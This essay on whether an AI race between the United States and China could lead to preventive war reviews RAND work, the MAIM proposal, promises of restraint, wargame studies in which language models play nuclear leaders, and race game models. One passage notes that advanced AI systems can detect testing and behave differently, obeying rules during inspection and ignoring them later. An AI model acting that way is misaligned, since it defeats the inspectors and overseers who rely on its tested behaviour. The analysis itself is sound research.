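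Slow diffusion after a sudden breakthrough may be more dangerous than slow progress throughout. If a rival's models leapt ahead this year but its army would take five years to benefit, other governments would have five years to foresee their decline and act. Germany was in a similar position before 1914, with its deadline of 1917. A breakthrough that changed the military balance overnight would give rivals no time to attack, whereas decades of gradual change would give both sides time to bargain. Ding's argument is therefore most reassuring if the inventions also come gradually.

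### How much an advantage would be worth in war

Even a rapid shift gives no reason to fight if it is small. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would bring real military advantages, but smaller ones than many people expect. One reason is that intelligence cannot remove chance from a contest with a capable enemy. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had recognized the deception in time, they could have cut off the German army. AGI might identify the best plan available, but that plan could still fail.

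There are also limits to how quickly AI could shift power. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and simple nets, and firepower is so great that no weapon survives for long on the battlefield. An army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of new machines, so its factories would limit what it could do. Even victory might not bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan despite its military strength. Weisiger concludes that military AI will destabilize politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

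Cyber warfare is the hardest case for this argument, and Weisiger accepts that AGI might be most effective there. He replies that governments already isolate their most critical systems from outside networks. But isolation protects a missile command better than it protects a power grid or a bank, and an attacker could do great damage without disarming its opponent.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, doubts that AGI would cause a decline large enough to justify it. He makes the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on its size and strength relative to its enemies. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to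 invade. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not change this. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder by using decoys or choosing its moves at random. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake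 Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

People who think superintelligence could break deterrence expect it to overcome several of these obstacles at once. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists what they think AGI might provide: irresistible military and cyber power, defences against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. The leading country might find most of a rival's submarines, disrupt its communications and shoot down the few missiles that remained, so no single capability would have to be perfect. Fearon offers a countermeasure for nearly every threat, but countermeasures take time, and he admits that their speed would depend on politics and organization. If one side got superintelligence a year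 before the other, it might be able to act before its rival had adapted.

Fearon objects that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy makes sense, because there will always be another threat that nothing can stop. He concedes that mind control would defeat his argument. His objection to unlimited speculation is fair, but it does not settle what a system much more capable than any human expert could do within a few years. His most convincing point is that even such a system could not guarantee success. The leading state would have to risk its cities on an untested plan, for a gain that few governments would think worth the risk.

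But the rival may not be sure that the leader sees it this way. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Fearon's countermeasures could add to the fear, since a country that found nuclear bombs hidden in its cities would feel less safe. He acknowledges that the race to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers.

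Beliefs can also make a preventive attack less likely. Mueller points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, because it expects to copy the technology and put it to better use. Spying on American laboratories would then make more sense than attacking them, since an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s, followed by more than a few years of adoption, so his argument depends on a follower having time to catch up. It would be much weaker in an intelligence explosion, because a country that was a year behind might never catch up.

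### A Chinese view of AI and the trap

Cai argues that AI both strengthens and weakens the logic of the Thucydides trap. AI can shift power within a few years rather than over decades, and it makes power harder to judge. The superpowers could count each other's warheads in the Cold War, but neither China nor the United States can reliably measure what the other's models could do in a war. Civilian systems are easy to adapt for military use, so even ordinary commercial progress may look threatening. Each country also thinks time is against it. American officials fear that China will overtake them by using AI more widely, while the Chinese fear that export controls will keep them permanently behind.

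Cai sets four restraints against this. Chips and AI products depend on supply chains that run through both countries. Some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, threaten everyone, and both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Researchers still share code and papers across borders. Control of AI is also divided among many companies and countries, so no state can easily monopolize it. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", in which competition stays intense but both sides have reasons to limit it.

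Cai's account of how AI could intensify the rivalry is more convincing than the list of restraints. Britain and Germany also had close economic ties when they went to war in 1914. The ties between the United States and China are weakening, because the United States is restricting China's access to chips and American companies are trying to stop distillation. Cai also wants China to become self-sufficient in chips and models, which is a sensible response to American controls but would remove some of the dependence that is supposed to keep the peace.

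### Three outcomes in the two-period example

The table applies the two-period example to different ways AI might shift power. War again reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.2, and the chances of winning are only illustrative.

| What AI does | Declining state | Its chance of winning now | Later | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pulls away from a rival that is already weaker | Challenger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace |
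| Leader pulls away from a rival that could win a local war now | Challenger | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| Challenger draws level | Leader | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| Leader gains a near-monopoly, then loses it | Leader | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | War |
| Capability spreads widely | Leader | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.45 | Peace |

If the United States pulls ahead, the risk of war depends largely on how likely China thinks it is to win one today. In this example, a challenger with less than an even chance never attacks, however far it expects to decline. The closest precedent is the late Soviet Union, which was falling behind and did not fight. But to keep the peace, the leader has to give the challenger a larger share of the prize now. If strengths stayed the same, a challenger with a 0.4 chance of winning would accept 0.4 of the first period's prize. If it expects its chance to drop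 to 0.1, it needs at least 0.6, because it can't count on getting anything later. A government that is about to become much stronger may see little reason to give more.

China would have a better chance in a war close to its own coast than in a general contest with the United States. If Chinese leaders thought they could win such a war now but would lose it once American AI reached the battlefield, they would be in much the same position as German leaders in 1914. A widely shared forecast of when AGI would arrive could then serve as a deadline, as 1917 did for Germany.

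If China caught up gradually, the shift would look more like the United States outgrowing Britain. In the table, a fall from 0.7 to parity is not enough to make the leader attack. But Britain had more urgent rivals and could safely give up things the Americans wanted, advantages the United States would lack. In an AI rivalry, the obvious concession is access to advanced chips, which would strengthen the challenger. If China leapt far ahead instead of drawing level, the United States would be in Germany's position.

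The fourth row shows a less obvious danger. A state that gains a near-monopoly of advanced AI has more to lose when others copy the technology, so it has a reason to fight even to stop them from catching up. Mueller mentions this motive too. The American atomic monopoly was such a case, though it ended without a war.

If capability spreads widely, the balance of power hardly changes and neither side has a reason to fight. The peace could still fail in the way Rovner fears. If AI convinced each government that it had a 0.7 chance of winning, each would value war at 1.2. Those values add up to 2.4, but there is only 2 to divide over the two periods, so no settlement could satisfy both. This outcome is closer to Rovner's account of Athens and Sparta than to either of Britain's rivalries or Germany's with Russia.

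Whether a successful attack would solve the attacker's problem matters as much as the odds of success, as it did for Britain. Bombing data centres would not stop AI for good, since a country can rebuild them and keep copies of its models elsewhere. In a slow marathon like the one Ding describes, a delay of a year or two would matter little. In an intelligence explosion, the same delay might decide who gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. A temporary setback to a rival therefore seems more valuable to people who expect AI to advance quickly.

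Inspection could help if each side could see what the other was building. In their chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Brundage is more hopeful about inspecting the largest projects. Advanced chips are few enough to track, and each can do only a limited number of calculations, so inspectors might account for most of a country's computing power without reading all its software. If he is right, a large AI project would be easier to verify than Cai's comparison with warheads suggests. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster but more open race might be safer.

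The cost of war matters more than any of these differences. Any cost above 0.8 would produce peace in every row of the table, and the cost of a nuclear exchange would be far higher. If Fearon is right that AI cannot remove the threat of retaliation, neither a fast shift nor a large one gives a clear-headed government a reason to start a full-scale war. The risk would come from attacks a government thought it could keep limited, or from a leader who believed the threat of retaliation no longer held.

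## Studies of whether AI competition would lead to preventive war

Researchers who have applied the theory of preventive war to AI disagree widely about the danger. Some think an attack on a rival's AI programme is unlikely, while others expect great powers to routinely threaten or carry out such attacks once superintelligence seems close. Most of them reason from the commitment problem, as Fearon and Powell do. They differ over what governments will believe AI can do and whether an attack could stop a rival without consequences that outweigh the benefit.

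### RAND's framework

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how continued rapid progress toward AGI would affect international stability. They list the variables that make preventive war attractive, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

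Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four main variables in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*). They are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive strategy would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The last variable covers intolerable peacetime demands as well as invasion. As in Fearon's model, a government may attack because it expects a stronger rival to make such demands.

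A simple calculation shows how the variables interact. Suppose a government counts being at its rival's mercy as a loss of 100. An attack would cost it 30 and have a 0.75 chance of stopping the rival's programme. The attack is then worthwhile if the government puts the risk of ending up at its rival's mercy above 40 percent (30 ÷ 75). That risk combines the first and last variables, since it depends on both how far power shifts and what the rival would do with its new strength. The numbers are only illustrative:

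| Cost of attacking | Chance that the attack works | Risk above which attacking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 80 | 0.75 | No risk is high enough |

The second row shows the effect of a policy that Burdette and Demelash discuss. If AGI depends on enormous computing facilities, a country could build dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres, so that an attack on a few sites would not stop the work. The last row is closer to a war between nuclear powers. A passage that Clark quotes sets very demanding conditions for an attack. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" only if they believed that AGI was about to put them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war.

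A state with a monopoly on AGI would have several advantages as an attacker over a state trying to prevent one. The state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act before AGI exists, on a forecast that may be wrong, and probably against a rival that is already ahead. A state that has AGI knows how valuable it is, and may be able to use it to make an attack easier and more effective. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly, but its officers doubted that their bombs could win a war quickly. If AGI could disable foreign laboratories through cyberattacks, a president would have less reason to hold back. The danger would then come from the ruling power, as in Allison's account of Sparta, but only after that power had widened its lead.

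Burdette and Demelash reason from theory, using scenarios, so "low" is a judgement that a reader could take to mean one in a hundred or one in ten. Their main comparison is also between preventive wars in the working paper but between preventive attacks in the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The difference matters because a state could sabotage a data centre without starting a war, and sabotage between nuclear powers is much easier to imagine than war.

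Under the framework, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers: telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also give them a reason to attack. A RAND summary reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

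### The case for expecting attacks

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are much more alarmed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, and to stop the project with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on chips and power supplies. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM already describes how states would behave, and they want governments to make it more stable so that the threat of sabotage keeps any country from racing ahead.

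Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks cause that delay, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds.

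This figure is the chance that attacks or threats succeed in slowing the United States, not the probability of war. Multiplying Delaney's estimates also gives a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Only some of the cases in that 17 percent would lead to war, because the United States might continue its work in hardened underground data centres. It might also avoid an open race if it expected to have to give way.

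Delaney is closer to Burdette and Demelash than he first appears, because a cyberattack alone could satisfy his second claim, whereas they give a low probability to war in their RAND paper. They still disagree about how readily leaders will come to believe in a decisive advantage. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves, though he accepts that Chinese officials may still find predictions of total dominance hard to take seriously.

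MAIM also depends on the speed of AI progress. China may not notice in time to act if progress is too fast, while the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow, because that advantage depends on the gap between the two countries' systems rather than on who reaches superintelligence a week earlier. Progress over months or a few years would probably give China both a reason and an opportunity to respond. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current language models can lead to superintelligence, so they may react too late if they are wrong.

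Even a well-informed government would find it difficult to choose when to attack. No single event makes an AI project intolerable, and the United States could add computing power little by little. Delaney considers two replies. The first is that an unclear limit can still deter, as when Russia does not know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot. The second is that a government can start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which show how serious it is and leave time to negotiate. But a rival that escalates gradually may let each of the leader's small steps pass until an attack would no longer work, as with the small demands in Fearon's later work.

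The two approaches lead to opposite policies. Burdette and Demelash discuss making data centres hard to destroy, to discourage attacks. A supporter of MAIM would want them to stay vulnerable, so that the threat of sabotage remains credible. Delaney suggests that MAIM supporters might build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and without the strongest cybersecurity. The choice depends partly on how hard it is to keep superintelligence under human control. If researchers need many more years to learn how, a slowdown forced by sabotage could be worth some risk of war. If they don't, protecting the data centres is safer.

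### A race that defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) use similar reasoning against Americans who want to race to build superintelligence. They argue that the two assumptions that might justify a race also give a rival that accepts them a strong reason to use force before it loses. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would increase the risk of losing control of the AI and would weaken liberal democracy.

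They call the situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so even two governments that trusted each other would be tempted to cheat. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. If superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a reliable way for each side to check on the other could be enough for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), writing on the legal site Just Security in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

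This is a strong objection to racing for anyone who holds both assumptions, but it does not predict what governments will do. Rival governments may disagree about whether a decisive advantage is possible. American leaders could race because they expect one, while Chinese leaders doubt it and see no reason to attack. A trust dilemma also requires both governments to see mutual restraint as the best outcome. If either thought it could win quickly and safely, the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

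In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat preventive war as one of several independent catastrophes that could follow from developing AGI, alongside the misuse of AI systems that obey their owners and a gradual takeover by AI. Their argument against racing could therefore still hold even if war turned out to be very unlikely.

### Reasons for doubt, and why they might fail

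Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take a position between the RAND analysis and MAIM in a later article, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They give three reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

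They think these restraints could still fail. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

The Cuban comparison supports their argument only in part. In 1962 the United States wanted the Soviet Union to remove particular missiles from a third country. American aircraft could photograph the missiles, and the Soviet Union could withdraw them without giving up its own deterrent. A country's domestic AI programme is harder to inspect and much more valuable to it. A government making the same kind of threat over such a programme would therefore be less likely to get its demands met without fighting. This might make the crisis more dangerous, or it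 might deter leaders from starting one.

Disbelief is the most likely of the three restraints to weaken. Rendall and colleagues themselves think coding agents may already show the early stages of AI improving AI. If leaders become convinced after doubting for a long time, they may also think they have little time left, as German leaders did before 1914.

War could also start over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once that fighting had begun. If great wars grow out of smaller disputes, as Kim and Morrow think, this kind of escalation is more plausible than a sudden attack on data centres in peacetime. Even if fear of American AI didn't start the conflict, it could give China a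 reason to widen it.

They also doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They point out that China has not publicly behaved as if it were, and that the American government has been inconsistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

Their example of such talk is Graham Allison. They quote passages, which they trace to his writings of 2020 and 2024, in which he puts AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and says that the United States can compete and win. This advice fits his view of the Cold War as a model but is harder to reconcile with his claim that peace requires painful adjustments from both sides. The Soviet Union also kept its nuclear deterrent until the end of the Cold War, while China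 would lose that protection if winning the AI race gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

### Which history the authors use

These authors draw most of their history from the nuclear age. Burdette and Demelash cite studies of nuclear proliferation and of the sanctions meant to prevent it, along with articles by Fearon and by Debs and Monteiro. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base MAIM on nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which the three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Delaney observes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, so ideas about strategy can change quickly.

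Rendall and colleagues cite Thucydides and Copeland's history of major wars for the claim that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war. They also mention Bernard Baruch's failed plan for atomic energy. But neither their article nor Delaney's post discusses a peaceful power transition.

The omission matters because studying only wars cannot show how often frightened states attack. Britain in 1896, the United States during its atomic monopoly and the Soviet Union in the 1980s all had reason to fear decline, but none started a preventive war. These cases support Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely.

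Past peaceful power transitions are less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, because a Chinese government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have more to fear than Britain or the Soviet Union did. The closest match is the period from 1945 to 1949, but the country about to lose its advantage then was the United States, which held the nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had reason to fear the American bomb but could not have destroyed the American programme.

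### Can the leader promise restraint?

If the United States might soon gain a monopoly on advanced AI, it could try to make that prospect less frightening to rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how it could promise never to "trample" another country, which means using AI to threaten that country's survival. They are not sure that AI could ever make trampling possible, because the United States would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation below a disastrous level. But a rival that believed trampling was possible might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

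They answer two objections at the start. The first is that reassurance would be an undeserved concession to adversaries. They reply that its purpose is to protect the United States from a very damaging war, even one it would probably win, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. The second objection is that private companies, not the government, are building the most powerful AI. They reply that rivals may not see much difference. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

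Patell and Guest then identify two reasons why a promise might not be believable. One is the "power shift problem": a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be too small once AI has made it far richer and stronger. A government that would lose 10 in trade and reputation by breaking a promise will keep it when it could gain 5 by breaking it, but perhaps not when it could gain 100. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had its advantage, and then attack.

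The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A president may sincerely promise restraint but leave office before the promise matters, or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A rival has little evidence about how anyone would behave with so much power, because nobody has ever had it.

Public promises can normally help because leaders suffer for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Governments also usually keep their promises partly because they will have to deal with each other again, but a state with overwhelming power needs future cooperation less. Delaney similarly argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), which he posted as OscarD, that if a country has a decisive strategic advantage, then by definition nobody can hold it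 to the treaties it signed earlier.

The more promising options are what Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible afterwards. They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing an AI system's behavior, and using hardware to keep AI from gaining certain capabilities. Delaney describes a strict version of the sovereignty rules, in which American AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction.

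China would have to be able to check that such a rule worked. This would be difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues note, advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A model might follow the rule during an inspection and ignore it later. The United States might also be unwilling to show its most valuable systems to a rival, or to give up control over what their successors could do.

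These difficulties are greatest if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest stress that real governments would be much less sure. Suppose China would attack if it put the risk of being trampled above 40 percent, as in the first row of the earlier table, and saw a 70 percent chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it. If China were certain of that advantage, American reassurances would have to lower the 70 percent to 40. But suppose China saw only an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage was possible and, if it was, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it. The total risk would then be 45 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7), and a modest effort at reassurance could prevent an attack by lowering the 70 percent to about 62.

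The promise might also need to hold for only a few years, if China expected to catch up by then. Delaney adds that even a dominant United States might find that crushing China would do it too much harm, since it would lose trade and might still face some surviving nuclear weapons. China could more easily believe the promise if the United States had little to gain by breaking it.

The peaceful cases suggest caution about relying on promises. Germany's neighbours could believe its promises in 1990 partly because the United States stood behind them, but no stronger country could guarantee an American promise to China. The dispute over what James Baker told Gorbachev about NATO that year also gives Chinese leaders a reason to discount informal assurances. But the superpowers did sometimes help each other avoid disaster. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States shared information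 with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They likewise propose sharing research on how to keep AI under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

Michael Mazarr of RAND offers a broader alternative to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on resilience in their "rideout" strategy, inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They would strengthen the systems that AI depends on so that attacking them would bring little benefit. This approach would also avoid disrupting American progress.

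A great advantage of resilience is that neither side has to trust the other, but it could make the years before it is complete more dangerous. If China feared American superintelligence and saw the United States moving its data centres underground, it might decide that it had to attack before the work was finished. Germany had a similar worry about Russia's new railways. Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't reduce the fear that leads a government to consider one, so it works best alongside some form of assurance.

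None of these measures solves the commitment problem if AI gives one state unlimited freedom of action. Patell and Guest accept that a promise of restraint would be hard to make credible in that case, and think that doing so might require both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Keeping the two countries' AI capabilities roughly equal, or not building superintelligence at all, would give China less need to trust American intentions, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Patell and Guest's proposal would let it keep.

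## Simulations and game models of power shifts

Simulations and formal models are the only evidence about power shifts that researchers can produce on demand. Researchers can repeat an invented crisis as often as they like and change one condition at a time, but they can't rerun 1914 without Russia's new railways. However, the designer of a simulation or model chooses its rules, and those rules may already determine the result.

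### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models, all since superseded, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the superpowers around 1960. Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while Beta has a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

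Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear war against cities. The side that chose the more severe option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made the action more severe than intended, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

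Two of the seven scenarios describe a power transition. Alpha is the rising challenger in one and the declining leader in the other. The instructions tell the rising state that this is its moment to challenge the established order, and the declining state that looking weak will speed up its decline. Payne found preventive reasoning in every power-transition game, and aggressors escalated faster in them. Payne concludes that the results validate the core predictions of power transition theory.

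### How much of the result came from the instructions

In one of these games, Claude justified a bold opening by writing that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". It later called the phrase an instruction. The sentence does not appear in the scenario text that Payne published, so it probably came from a separate briefing for the aggressor. Payne lists reasoning of this kind as evidence that the models saw a window of opportunity, but if the briefing told Claude that the chance might not come again, repeating it shows only that Claude had read the briefing.

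Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models, and replies that they behaved very differently under identical instructions. This answers the objection well for behaviour that varied, such as how far each model escalated, but not for preventive reasoning, which appeared in every power-transition game and which the instructions had suggested.

The models were also trained on many human texts about strategy, probably including the theories that Payne was testing. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' escalation on this training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. When a model's output casts it as a declining hegemon that cannot risk looking weak, the output may be repeating a theory from the training text rather than providing independent evidence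 for it.

The sample is small even by the standards of the historical datasets. At most six of the 21 games used a power-transition scenario, and Claude played in all or all but one of them. Six out of six is compatible with an underlying rate as low as 61 percent. Fast escalation by aggressors also can't be read as risk-taking by rising states, because Payne made Alpha the aggressor in every game, including those in which Alpha was the declining power.

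Payne's study, like Allison's, lacks a comparison group. Payne reports how often preventive reasoning appeared in power-transition games, but not how often it appeared in the other scenarios. It might have been just as common there, since in several of them the models were also told that time was running out.

The scoring also made war attractive. Combat in Payne's game wore down each side's forces but, unlike war in the bargaining model, destroyed none of the prize. The score counted only territory, and a state could win outright with a nuclear strike. The players could not sign a binding division of the land, and a side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost ground. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules make it less puzzling, because a concession gained a side very little.

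### Deadlines and goals

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, but it escalated further and won more often in games that ended on a fixed turn. Without a deadline, the median of its highest escalation in each game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, that median rose to threatening an all-out nuclear strike, and it won six of eight games. In one of these, a winner-take-all contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and launched a limited nuclear attack, reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

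GPT-5.2's position on that last turn was like Germany's before 1914, and its choice somewhat supports the idea that a forecast date for AGI could act as a deadline. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect cannot be fully separated from the rest of the scenario. In one story, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated.

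Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result when they changed the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026) describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The two sides avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance in its favour, the models still avoided war and staged no demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

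In this experiment a modest power shift did not lead to war, but a demand to win did. If that result held up, it would fit Organski and Kugler's view that a challenger has to be dissatisfied as well as strong. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the free-form moves made their result differ from Payne's.

They also found that France invaded Russia in 1812 in every one of their Napoleonic games, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This is a reason to distrust models in historical settings, because a model trained on accounts of what happened may simply repeat it. That would be a serious problem for anyone replaying Britain's choices in 1896 or Germany's in 1914. Running the same model a thousand times would not help, because each run would have the same bias.

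### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Formal models avoid this problem because anyone can check each step. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, each of which either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risks. One country is certain to get AGI first and gains A, while the other gains a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI.

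Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 0.2 chance of being first. The expected payoffs are then:

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for the faster, 42 for the slower | 58 for the faster, 22 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

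With a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 60, although both would have got 70 by holding back. With a cost of 30, the game is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A country that expects its rival to hold back gets 70 by doing the same and 58 by accelerating, while one that expects its rival to accelerate gets 40 by accelerating and only 22 by holding back.

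In general, restraint is stable if the shared danger, c, is greater than the expected gain from getting ahead of a rival that holds back, which is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). Here that gain is 0.3 × 60, or 18. Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint holds in this model only if c is above that threshold.

The threshold depends on how much power the second country would gain from AI. If it could copy the technology and gain 80 instead of 40, the threshold would fall from 18 to 6. If it gained almost nothing, as it might if the first country had a decisive strategic advantage, the threshold would rise to about 30. Restraint is therefore easier when the technology spreads quickly and harder when countries believe the winner will take everything.

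With the same numbers and a shared loss of 30, holding back is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to hold back too (18 ÷ 30). That threshold rises to 90 percent if the shared loss is 20, and falls to 20 percent if the loss is 90. Inspection would therefore matter most when the two governments think the shared loss is only slightly greater than the advantage.

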